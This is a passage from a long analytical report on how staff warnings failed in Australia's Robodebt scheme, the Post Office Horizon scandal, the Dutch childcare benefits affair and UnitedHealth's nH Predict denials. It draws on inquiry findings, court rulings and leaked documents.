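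In early 2017, Anne Pulford of DSS wrote new advice that defended averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission concluded that she most likely knew it was wrong and that pressure from a DSS manager had influenced her, although it did not find that the manager had dictated the text. DSS first withheld her 2014 advice from the Ombudsman, then sent both versions and falsely explained that DHS had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. The Ombudsman's April report relied heavily on DSS's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme.

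Renée Leon replaced Campbell as secretary of DHS later that year. In March 2018, after a tribunal member had ruled against averaging, Leon asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino said they had not. Leon had played no part in designing the scheme and might have welcomed a frank answer, as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary acknowledges. But a frank answer would have led Leon to ask why Musolino had not given the same advice in 2017, and Musolino could have faced criticism and possibly discipline. Someone who stays silent about a fault for a year can therefore have more to lose by raising it than they did at the start, even if their new boss is willing to listen.

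Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at DSS, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017. Her superiors at first refused her request for outside advice, but a manager approved it in mid-2018. In August the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft advice on the legality of averaging. Lumley prompted a colleague to raise it with the manager, gave the manager a folder with a chronology and all the legal advice, and emailed again in December. The manager did nothing to have the draft finalised or to brief the minister. The Royal Commission suggested that the manager had "dithered" because she knew how awkward the advice would be for Campbell, who by then ran DSS. More than a year after the draft arrived, DHS was still raising unlawful debts.

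Lawsuits by two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, finally forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful. Masterton's case led the department to consult the Australian Government Solicitor, which advised that she had a good chance of winning and recommended an opinion from senior counsel. After a five-month delay in preparing the brief, the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, gave an opinion in September 2019. The opinion reached the minister five weeks later, and in November the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income.

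### Savings, ministers and intimidating managers

DHS had promised money that it could not raise lawfully. The budget included $4.77 billion in savings from the scheme between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The Royal Commission estimated the actual savings at $406 million and the costs at $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. According to the commission, the staff who designed the scheme were under pressure to "just get it done", and concerns about its poor development went "either unexpressed or unheard". Once the scheme was running, stopping it "was never an option" because of the focus on savings.

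Whether ministers applied this pressure directly is disputed. The Royal Commission held that Morrison had made his wish for savings very clear, and it blamed this pressure for the departments' failure to give him frank advice. It also found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why legislation was no longer needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, cleared him of corruption. Morrison was presenting 51 budget proposals to a committee that met for four to six hours at a time, and the investigators thought he had more likely relied on his officials than noticed the inconsistency. Every official they asked about it said he had not told them he wanted to avoid legislation. Campbell denied that ministers had pressured her, according to The New Daily's *Top bureaucrat Kathryn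 Campbell ‘did not notice’ major robodebt change* (2023).

Both accounts can be true. Officials who know how much a minister wants a saving may play down the obstacles without being told to. The disciplinary inquiry described senior officials who earned a reputation as "deliverers" and whose bad behaviour was overlooked because they got results. More junior staff saw this and gave less candid advice.

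Witnesses described Golightly shouting at staff, making personal comments and losing her temper, The Mandarin reported. She died in 2021, so nobody has heard her side. The National Anti-Corruption Commission listed Golightly's "unreasonable pressure on her staff" among the main causes of Withnell's misconduct. The others were her staff's "profound ignorance" of welfare law, their failure to involve the department's own lawyers properly and a rushed timetable. The Commission thought competent independent advice before the Cabinet committee met would very likely have stopped the scheme, or at least stopped it from going ahead without new legislation.

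That investigation found two of the six corrupt. Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigation did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to it could not be used in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four (Morrison, Campbell, Musolino and DSS official Catherine Halbert) but agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration".

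The disciplinary inquiry reached further down the ranks. It examined 16 people and found that 12 had breached the public service's code of conduct a combined 97 times, most often by failing to act with care and diligence. It named only Campbell and Leon, according to SBS. Campbell's 12 breaches included failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblower complaints and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny, The New Daily reported. Current employees received only reprimands, fines or demotions. Those who had left faced no penalty except having to disclose the breach, if asked, when applying for public service work in the next five years. The penalty for silence (D in the earlier formula) was therefore close to zero for an official near retirement.

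### Fear, deafness and concealment

Compliance officers, the union, lawyers, the tax office, welfare charities and a tribunal all gave warnings about Robodebt, but for several years none of them stopped the scheme. Fear alone does not explain this, because it would have kept most of those warnings from being made. Taylor sent her emails without a guarantee against dismissal, so having one would not have made them more effective. Her case fits the third of the four explanations set out earlier, in which staff raise a concern and nobody acts on it.

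Withnell told the Royal Commission that he had understood the DSS advice "at all times". He and his colleagues understood the objection well enough to know which words to take out. A better channel for feedback would not have changed their minds, because they were trying to hide the information it would have carried.

Fear is more evident among middle and senior staff. One of the scheme's designers testified to a fear of delivering "bad news" to Campbell, and the Royal Commission offered this as one possible reason why Campbell never received the brief on the pilot. Lawyers and managers were senior enough for their warnings to carry weight, but several of them softened a warning, left it in draft or kept it to themselves. Their caution helps to explain why warnings from below achieved so little, because Taylor and Lumley needed somebody senior to take up the matter. Speaking up seems futile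 to a junior officer partly because people two or three levels above her are afraid.

Some front-line staff were afraid as well. Johnson (2023) reported on late submissions to the Royal Commission from staff who said that they and their bosses had known the debts were illegal. More than three years after the government had stopped averaging, they still refused to give their names because they feared repercussions. The inquiry heard mainly from people willing to give evidence, so its evidence cannot show how many others said nothing at the time. The Royal Commission declined to assume that its staff witnesses were typical.

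The officials the Royal Commission criticised mostly said they had not known, had not noticed or had not been responsible. Campbell accepted that the 2015 Cabinet proposal was apt to mislead but called her failure to correct it an "oversight". The Royal Commission concluded that she knew it was misleading and "chose to stay silent". The New Daily (2023) reported that Paul McBride, a senior DSS official, said it was "not his responsibility" to stop the scheme and that he had no authority over it. He had helped warn DHS in 2014 that the plan needed new legislation, and he said he learned only in January 2017 that DHS was using averaging anyway. The Royal Commission did not accept that he had been unaware until then.

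Other officials told the disciplinary inquiry that they were too busy. One had received an average of 4,000 emails a month, or about 200 per working day, and a warning from a compliance officer could easily get lost among that many. The inquiry agreed that the volume was unrealistic but gave little weight to busyness as an excuse, since almost everyone who offered it was senior enough to rearrange the work. Busyness also can't explain the decisions to delete a phrase or withhold a document.

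This testimony was given years after the events, by people who knew how the scheme had turned out. Staff had reason to remember their doubts as stronger than they were, and managers to remember knowing less than they did. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme quoted emails and briefs at length because direct evidence was so scarce. Those documents are strong evidence of what people wrote and received, but much weaker evidence of why they acted. For example, the finding that Musolino kept quiet because her superiors did not want the advice is an inference from what she knew and did not write.

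### What the Royal Commission recommended for staff and automation

Four of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations bear directly on whether a future warning would work:

- **13.1:** Services Australia should set up "genuine and receptive consultation" with front-line staff when it designs and introduces new programs.
- **13.2:** It should give those staff better ways to send feedback, and managers should have a process for reviewing and answering it.
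- **17.1:** The government should consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. People affected should have a clear route to a review, departments should explain the automation in plain language on their websites, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms.
- **17.2:** The government should consider creating or expanding a body with power to monitor and audit automated decision-making, including its fairness and its technical workings.

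In November 2023 the government agreed to all the formal recommendations, in full or in principle, according to Victoria Legal Aid. Progress since then is easier to trace for the recommendations about Cabinet papers and lawyers than for these four. In February 2026 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the government had implemented the changes to legal advice in budget proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman, and most of those for government lawyers. The update did not cover consultation with staff or the oversight of automation. Before the Royal Commission reported, the government had told it that Services Australia had introduced leadership sessions, training on how to escalate issues and internal complaint mechanisms. The Commission thought these "may go some way" towards preventing a repeat.

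The wording allows a government to consider an audit body without creating one. Under 13.2, Taylor should have received an answer, but it would have come from the management that was defending the scheme. The disciplinary inquiry wanted staff to be able to take a concern outside their usual reporting line, which Taylor had in effect already done by writing to the head of the department.

An outside auditor of the kind proposed in 17.2 could have checked a sample of averaged debts against pay slips, as DHS officers used to do, without needing a brave employee to tell it where to look. But it would have needed the power to collect the records itself. The Ombudsman was also outside both departments, and he depended on them to hand over the advice that showed the scheme was unlawful.

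## The Post Office Horizon and Dutch childcare benefit inquiries

The officials who ran Robodebt hid legal advice while they defended a budget saving. The British Post Office had more to hide, because it prosecuted people using figures from Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and maintained. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters, the people who run local branches, on this evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

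A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams heard 298 witnesses over 226 days, according to *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report* by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen. The inquiry published its first report volume, on the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, in July 2025. The other five will trace events from the creation of Horizon onwards. In July 2026, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that they were still "some months away", partly because he must first warn everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies. For now, the courts have made the fullest findings on who knew what.

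### How Horizon produced a shortfall

Horizon recorded each transaction at a branch and calculated how much cash should be there. If the subpostmaster counted less, the difference was a shortfall. Suppose a branch starts the day with £10,000 and pays out a £500 pension in cash, which leaves £9,500. If a fault makes Horizon record the payment as money received, it calculates that the branch should have £10,500 and reports a shortfall of £1,000, even though no money is missing.

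Subpostmasters could not dispute a figure on the Horizon system. As the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) explains, they had to declare their accounts at the end of each trading period before the branch could start the next one. The Post Office told them to pay any shortfall themselves or have it deducted from their future income. If they rang the helpline to object, the Post Office still treated the sum as an undisputed debt. Some who couldn't pay signed accounts showing that the cash was there, so a software fault could lead an honest person to commit the crime of false accounting.

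Josephine Hamilton rang the Horizon helpdesk 26 times in under three years. A Post Office investigator reported finding no evidence that she had stolen anything, but the Post Office charged her with theft. It then agreed to drop the charge if she admitted false accounting, repaid £36,644 and did not blame Horizon. She pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2007.

Fujitsu held a record of every keystroke at each branch, which could have helped settle such disputes. But its contract with the Post Office limited the number of requests for this data, and in 2009 staff objected to a defence request because of the cost.

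### The engineers who repaired the accounts

Richard Roll worked in Fujitsu's support centre from January 2001 to August 2004. He told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that roughly once a week his team of about 25 to 30 people encountered software faults that affected branch accounts. Their main job was to keep transactions moving, because Fujitsu could owe large penalties for delays. They passed definite bugs to the developers, but Roll described finding problems in the code as "a bonus".

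Roll once told his manager, Mik Peach, that the system surely needed rewriting. According to Roll, Peach agreed but said it would never happen, because Fujitsu lacked the money and staff and did not want to upset the supplier of a product Horizon depended on.

The team sometimes corrected a branch's data without telling the subpostmaster. When it did tell her, it usually did not say that faulty code was the cause. Roll was fairly sure that other branches with the same bug were not told the cause either. The nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed also fixed the immediate problem and moved on, but in Horizon's case the habit kept subpostmasters from learning that others had the same trouble.

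Roll understood that when the engineers found no bug, the Post Office and probably Fujitsu's management assumed that the subpostmaster was to blame. But he also said that his team sometimes could not work out what had gone wrong, so their failure to find a bug was weak evidence that there wasn't one.

Roll did not know then that the Post Office was prosecuting people. Fujitsu put forward the manager of its cryptographic keys to give evidence about the support team's work, and Roll did not think anyone had ever asked him. If they had, he said, he would "probably" have described the faults. He came forward years after leaving, when something he saw or read about the prosecutions made him think subpostmasters might be taking the blame for faults he had helped to patch. By then Fujitsu could no longer dismiss him, but he still faced a day and a half of cross-examination in the High Court, and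 the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson drafted a rebuttal for a former colleague to turn into a statement. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Response to Richard Roll* called him conscientious but not a "technical person".

Roll was recalling events from two decades earlier and often said he couldn't remember, but records from the time support his general picture. In April 2001 Fujitsu logged complaints from several branches about "phantom" sales that nobody had made. Royal Mail engineers visited one branch and saw them happen. Fujitsu still blamed operator error, a conclusion that the High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, later called "simply and entirely unsupportable".

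### What an admission would have cost

In August 2010 Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, wrote a report that defended Horizon and considered whether to commission an independent review. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court. If people thought the Post Office doubted Horizon, he wrote, it would have to stop all its prosecutions, and this would "beg a question for the Court of Appeal" about people it had already sent to prison. The Post Office did not appoint outside reviewers until 2012.

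Each new conviction made it harder to admit the problem. If the thousand convictions had been spread evenly over 16 years, at about 60 a year, an admission after two years would have put about 120 in doubt, and one after ten years about 600. The convictions also seemed to prove that Horizon worked. When the Post Office's board asked for reassurance about the system in January 2012, part of the answer was that the business had won every criminal case that relied on it. The defendants in those cases had not seen the records of bugs.

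Another document from 2010 shows people weighing these risks directly. Staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug that was affecting about 40 branches, and a note for the meeting set out three ways to deal with it:

- Fujitsu could alter the branch figures, which might prompt questions about tampering.
- It could correct the accounts through the normal refund process, which might reveal to branches that Horizon could lose data.
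- The Post Office could leave the branch data alone and write off the loss, although some branches might be owed money.

The note also mentioned the possible effect on ongoing court cases and the risk of giving branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". These people had recognised the fault and were worried about others finding out.

The same concern affected how lawyers handled individual defendants. After the Post Office won its case against Seema Misra in October 2010, one of its senior lawyers hoped the result would dissuade others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". A disclosure officer in her case had marked an article about Horizon's reliability as sensitive because the defence could use it. Misra had supplied the article herself, so marking it sensitive did not disadvantage her, but the decision shows how the officer understood the job. Hamilton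 and three other appellants received plea deals on condition that they did not blame Horizon.

The Court of Appeal concluded that only "a strong reluctance" to let other subpostmasters learn of the faults in Horizon could explain the Post Office's conduct. The judges made no finding on whether individual staff believed in the system or hid their doubts for fear of upsetting other cases, and they rejected the argument that the Post Office had prosecuted people to collect compensation. They saw no criticism of the approach by an employee in any document from the time. Perhaps hardly anyone objected, or people may have objected only by phone or in person, and by 2013 some of them had good reason to avoid putting things in writing.

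### The expert witness and the barrister

Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon since 1996, provided evidence for many prosecutions. He usually ended his statements by affirming that Horizon would "accurately record all data" entered into it.

In July 2012 the Post Office hired the investigators Second Sight. Their interim report a year later described two defects that had affected 62 and 14 branches. The Post Office had learned of the second defect only when it recurred and a subpostmaster reported an unexplained shortfall. The Post Office's first investigation found nothing, so it wrote the money off. Fujitsu investigated again in early 2013 and found the bug. A complaint from a branch could therefore expose a fault in Horizon if someone continued to investigate it.

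Jenkins had told Second Sight about both bugs. Simon Clarke, a barrister at Cartwright King, a law firm that worked on the Post Office's prosecutions, then read the statements Jenkins had signed between October 2012 and April 2013 and found that none mentioned either bug. In *Advice on the Use of Expert Evidence*, Clarke (2013) told the Post Office on 15 July that Jenkins had broken his duty as an expert and should not give evidence again. He added that some people who had already been convicted were entitled to know about the bugs.

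Why Jenkins left them out is disputed. The Herald reported that he told the inquiry the Post Office had wanted a harsher witness statement and that its lawyer had gone over his draft. When he gave evidence in 2024, police were investigating him on suspicion of perjury and perverting the course of justice, according to The Independent. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether any witness had lied.

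Clarke had also advised the Post Office to collect all known Horizon faults in one place, and it set up a weekly conference call with minutes. After the third call, he heard that someone had ordered earlier minutes destroyed and that some staff did not want to take any more. He was told the reasoning was that "if it's not minuted it's not in the public domain", so the Post Office would not have to disclose it. In *Disclosure* (2013), a second advice that the inquiry has since made public, Clarke replied that an investigator who knows of a fault has a duty to record it and tell the prosecutor. He warned that deliberately keeping no record might amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice.

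Clarke was in a much better position to object than the benefits officer in the earlier example. Giving unwelcome legal advice was his job, and his professional code forbade him to go along with the practice, so he risked a real penalty if he stayed silent. He also protected himself by pointing out that his own document would become admissible if anyone claimed in court to have received different advice.

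The Post Office followed some of his advice. Its *Updated disclosure note in relation to the context for "The Clarke Advice"* describes how Cartwright King reviewed past cases to decide who should be told about the bugs. But the review went back only to January 2010, because the lawyers believed that the known bugs affected only the newer, online version of Horizon. This excluded Hamilton's conviction and all others from the system's first decade. Fraser later found that the older version was worse and "not remotely robust".

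In April 2015, the Post Office gave the July advice to the official body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice. The subpostmasters' lawyers first received it in November 2020, and five months later the Court of Appeal cleared 39 of the subpostmasters. Clarke has since said the Post Office "misled and deceived" him, BBC News reported in *Post Office 'misled and deceived me' says key lawyer*.

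Concern about legal exposure thus shaped what the Post Office recorded, what it told defendants and how it bargained over their pleas. Proposed duties of candour are meant to counter this motive, but requiring an organisation to disclose what it knows achieves little if staff can avoid writing it down.

### How Dutch parents came to owe whole years of benefit

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office, Toeslagen, pays childcare benefit in advance and can reclaim it if a later check finds a problem. From 2013 the office used a self-learning model that gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores by hand. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The officials who did the checks received no explanation of the scores.

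That official saw a file and a warning but not the reason for the warning, so could not judge whether that reason was sound. A high score could also make an ordinary gap in the paperwork look suspicious, even though parents with low scores could have the same gap without anyone checking.

The repayment rule then magnified small errors. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves and prove it. For years the office reclaimed the entire benefit if they could not account for the full amount. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. For example, a mother might receive a €10,000 benefit towards childcare costing €12,000 a year, but be able to prove that she paid the provider only €11,500. A proportional rule would reclaim about €417, because the missing €500 is about 4% of the cost. Under the all-or-nothing rule she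 owed €10,000, 24 times as much.

An official who found a real gap of €500 could therefore follow the rules correctly and still ruin a family. Checking the facts in the file could not prevent this, because the error was in the rule.

The best-known group of victims came from a fraud team's investigation, called CAF 11 or "Hawaï", rather than from the risk model. The team pursued a childminding agency, and the office stopped or reclaimed the benefits of parents who used it. Municipal health service reports that supposedly contained signs of fraud had triggered the investigation. A team leader who reviewed the file in 2019 found scattered and incomplete records that did not justify how the office had treated the parents. The accountancy firm PwC describes this review in *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), its investigation for the finance ministry into a warning that the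 office had received two years before the review.

### Sandra Palmen's memo

Sandra Palmen became the benefits office's coordinator for professional standards in September 2016. A member of the management team asked her to look into the Hawaï file. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled in favour of one of the parents, and two days later Palmen wrote a memo advising the office to settle with the parents and compensate them.

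One manager called the memo important and said it should go to the director, but wanted a sentence changed. Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal against the parent's earlier win, and that she would have advised against it. The new sentence said only that the office could or should have made a different choice. The memo kept its substance but no longer recorded that the managers had left out their own specialist.

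The management team discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March and set up a working group to negotiate with a lawyer for some of the parents. Palmen attended its second meeting. The office would not pay compensation until parents handed over evidence. The lawyer objected that demands for evidence had caused many of the problems, and wanted one settlement for all the clients. In June the lawyer suspended the talks. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on the case in August, and another attempt at negotiation failed.

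The managers listened to Palmen but then tried to carry out her advice on terms that defeated it. They still assumed that there had been signs of fraud. The state secretary, Menno Snel, was making the same assumption about the agency and the parents as late as March 2019. The working group had one good reason for caution, since a settlement without any right of appeal could harm the parents. The office also said that it had already ended its practice of suspending benefits before asking for evidence. But in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), Snel's successor agreed that acting on the memo at once could have prevented much misery.

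After the away day, the memo was almost lost. It had no date, addressee or signature, and nobody sent it to the team's secretary for filing. Auditors looking for documents on the case in 2018 searched file and folder names but not contents, and missed it. In June 2019, Snel asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier, and Palmen, who no longer held the post, sent the memo in again. The next day, an official asked a colleague not to circulate it or save it in the ministry's document system, and later said this was to keep the reconstruction of its history clean. Staff had mentioned the memo in a draft factsheet but left that factsheet out of the final set. PwC found no clear explanation for the omission.

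When a parliamentary inquiry asked for documents in August 2020, Palmen sent the memo a third time. The official collecting the papers did not pass it on, because the request covered only documents that had reached the tax authority's deputy director-general or someone more senior. This criterion excluded any warning that middle managers had blocked. Members of parliament learned of the memo because the draft factsheet was still in the archive, and they received a redacted copy that October.

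Palmen testified to the inquiry in November 2020. In December 2024 she joined the government as the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents. RTL Nieuws has since reported that the parents' lawyers were still not getting underlying documents, and that one party wanted to debate the matter with her.

### What the Dutch parliament concluded

*Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), the report of the 2020 inquiry, found that officials, lawmakers and administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. A second and more powerful parliamentary inquiry published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law") in 2024. In a debate in the lower house of parliament a year later, the MP Luc Stultiens said the second report's main message was that such a scandal could happen again tomorrow. He listed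 the Palmen memo among the many warnings the authorities had not taken seriously.

Parliament's rapporteurs noted in 2022 that PwC had left open two important points about the role of top officials and politicians in the response to the memo, according to a Tweede Kamer document. One of the managers from 2017 had refused to speak to PwC, although the firm did search that person's emails. PwC found no sign that the memo had left the benefits office before June 2019.

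### Where each warning stopped

The table applies the six steps from the first section to the people in both cases.

| Who | What they managed to do | Where the warning stopped | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpostmasters | Noticed shortfalls and reported them | Steps 3 and 6: they could not correct the figure, and the Post Office rejected their complaints | Lack of power, disbelief |
| Richard Roll | Corrected accounts, reported bugs, told his manager that Horizon needed rewriting | Step 6: the manager agreed but nothing followed | Cost |
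| Gareth Jenkins | Knew of two bugs and told Second Sight | Step 5: he left them out of his court statements | Disputed |
| Simon Clarke | Put the legal breach in writing | Step 6: the Post Office acted on only part of his advice | Legal exposure |
| Dutch officials checking high-risk claims | Examined the file | Steps 1 and 2: they did not know the reason for the score | Lack of information |
| Sandra Palmen | Put her advice before the management team | Step 6: managers demanded proof from the parents first | Disbelief |

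Four of the six rows end at the last step, as Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt did. Fear of dismissal explains none of those four well. Subpostmasters risked losing their branches, but many complained anyway. Fear for the organisation mattered most at the Post Office, and it affected people who might never have felt personally threatened. A lawyer who believed that Horizon worked could withhold an awkward document and think that she was protecting sound convictions.

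Legal exposure is harder to establish as a motive in the Dutch case. The office had just lost in court, and paying these parents could have encouraged others to claim. Members of parliament also asked about a 2017 guide that reportedly told new staff to leave the reports behind fraud investigations out of the document lists they sent to courts. But nobody has produced a Dutch equivalent of Ismay's report, in which a manager gives past cases as a reason not to investigate. The managers' belief that the parents had probably cheated is enough to explain why they asked for proof.

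That belief, like the Post Office's faith in Horizon, meant that the people with the least information had to prove the accusations against them wrong. Subpostmasters could not see Fujitsu's bug records, and parents did not know what had made them suspects.

### What inquiries cannot show

Inquiries follow disasters, so they cannot show how often warnings succeed. If 100 agencies had faulty software and staff warnings fixed it in 90, the other ten would cause scandals, and inquiries would find an ignored memo in each. If warnings had worked in only ten agencies, inquiries would still find an ignored memo in every scandal they examined, so their reports would look much the same.

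They also tend to exaggerate how often warnings fail at the last step. Palmen left a memo and Clarke left two advices, but an official who never noticed that a risk score was wrong, or who noticed and decided to keep quiet, left nothing to find. The four rows that end at step 6 therefore don't show that most warnings get that far.

The threat of prosecution can also make witnesses guarded. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, published on the website Post Office Scandal in 2026, reported that police were waiting for Williams's final report before recommending any charges. The people who know most about why the Post Office kept quiet may therefore still have a legal reason not to explain it.

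## Lawsuits, leaks and accident reports: insurers, hospitals, self-driving cars and military targeting

Public inquiries could demand the internal papers behind Robodebt and Horizon, but evidence about private insurers, hospitals, car developers and armies comes mostly from former staff, leaked files, lawsuits and accident investigators. Some claims are only allegations by plaintiffs or employees. Others come from leaked internal documents that journalists have seen. Organisations have admitted a few, and courts or official investigators have found others to be true. These sources are good evidence of how managers apply pressure, because targets and scorecards are written down, but poor evidence of how common the pressure is, because contented employees seldom contact reporters.

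### nH Predict and the 1% target

Medicare Advantage is a privately run alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum per member, so each extra day in a nursing home costs the insurer money. Many insurers hire naviHealth to manage these stays. In 2020 naviHealth became part of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare.

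naviHealth's nH Predict program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million past patients, then forecasts how many days of care the patient will need. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT described it in a 2023 series that made them Pulitzer Prize finalists. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, the forecast was 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17, although medical notes showed that she could not dress or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

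A forecast based on an average will be too short for many patients even if the average is right. Suppose five similar patients need 10, 12, 14, 20 and 27 days of care, an average of 16.6. An insurer that stopped paying after 17 days would cut off the two who need longer, one of them ten days early.

The forecast passed through two people before it affected the patient's care. A case manager who knew the patient gathered the records and ran the program, but could only recommend more care or a denial. A naviHealth physician, who might know only the file, then made the final decision.

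According to leaked documents, naviHealth expected case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' total days in nursing homes within 3% of the forecast. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. One case manager had 27 patients. If the program had forecast 17 days for each, a 1% margin on the total of 459 days would allow fewer than five extra days for all 27 together. One patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would exceed that, unless others left early. The 2023 figure included patients who soon went back to hospital, so a relapse could help a case manager meet the target.

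Former case managers alleged that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the length-of-stay target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing this and other goals. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so it's unclear whether she would have been fired for missing the length-of-stay target alone.

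naviHealth admitted that the 1% target existed. A spokesperson called it one of several measures, based on company-wide data, and said that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it. The company denied applying it to individual patients or judging employees on it alone. UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". Medical directors made the denials, it said, using Medicare's criteria.

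These replies don't rule out the pressure that staff described. A physician can apply the right criteria to every case and still never see a request for an extension because a case manager decided not to make one. The benefits officer risked little by cancelling one debt, but when staff have a target for agreeing with the system, every override counts against the person who makes it.

Some employees objected anyway, complaining in leaked messages from 2021 that physicians had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which traditional Medicare would normally cover. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", and told the employees to keep documenting their cases. A senior manager later told STAT that the company was not aware of these complaints, which, if true, means they went no further than the supervisor.

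Ross and Herman interviewed three former employees for their article on the targets. UnitedHealth says thousands of staff are involved in decisions to end coverage, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Three people can explain how a target worked, but they can't show how most of their colleagues responded to it. Several former employees also thought the program was useful, and one supported its aim of getting patients home sooner, where they are less likely to catch an infection.

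### What the Senate and federal inspectors found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It gives these figures for requests to admit UnitedHealthcare members to skilled nursing facilities (nursing homes that provide medical care and rehabilitation). The last column is the product of the two before it.

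| Year | Requests | Share denied at first | Approximate denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 215,469 | 1.4% | 3,000 |
| 2020 | 198,453 | 4.1% | 8,100 |
| 2021 | 252,873 | 7.3% | 18,500 |
| 2022 | 272,687 | 12.6% | 34,400 |

The first full year in which naviHealth handled these requests was 2022. The timing suggests a link, but other figures in the report make it less clear. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for the same facilities fell from 7.1% to 6.3% between 2019 and 2022. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for rehabilitation hospitals rose from 43.6% to 71.4%, but the company has told the Minnesota court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those. The figures also count refusals to admit patients, whereas the leaked targets concerned how long admitted patients stayed.

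The subcommittee's staff wrote that insurers "may be pressuring human reviewers" to follow predictions. They cited STAT's articles for the performance targets, so their report is not independent confirmation of those targets. They also found minutes from 2021 about a different UnitedHealthcare model. In testing, reviewers using that model handled cases faster and denied more of them. According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The model may have improved the reviewers' work, or it may have drawn their attention to reasons for denial.

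Later figures raise more doubt about the human check. In June 2026 the health department's inspector general reported on requests from June 2024. UnitedHealthcare had reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that patients or their providers appealed, according to a letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). UnitedHealthcare has said that only people can issue a final denial. If so, a person approved each of the denials that the company later reversed.

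The letter also reported that naviHealth denied admission to nursing-home residents more than three times as often as to other members. The senators argued that the problems had persisted or grown worse. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities did rise slightly, to 12.9%, but its rate for rehabilitation hospitals was 66%, lower than in 2022.

The reversal rate on appeal does not show how often denials are wrong overall. People who sue or criticise UnitedHealth often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces this figure to a lawsuit complaint, where it means the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how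 many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, and patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

UnitedHealthcare stopped funding 91-year-old Gene Lokken's rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family and other plaintiffs filed the lawsuit in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company let nH Predict end or deny coverage without reasonable standards for judging individual claims. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company doesn't use the program for coverage decisions and that the lawsuit "has no merit".

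The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract continue. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on whether they actually did, which the court has not yet ruled on.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about this kind of care. The order covers the period since November 2017, so lawyers can compare practices before and after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. The records could show how often managers punished people for departing from the forecast, which neither the leaks nor the Senate report could establish.

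The parties will next dispute whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose expert evidence on that question, and its *Minute Entry* (2026) extended the deadline to 14 October. Humana faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict.

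### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

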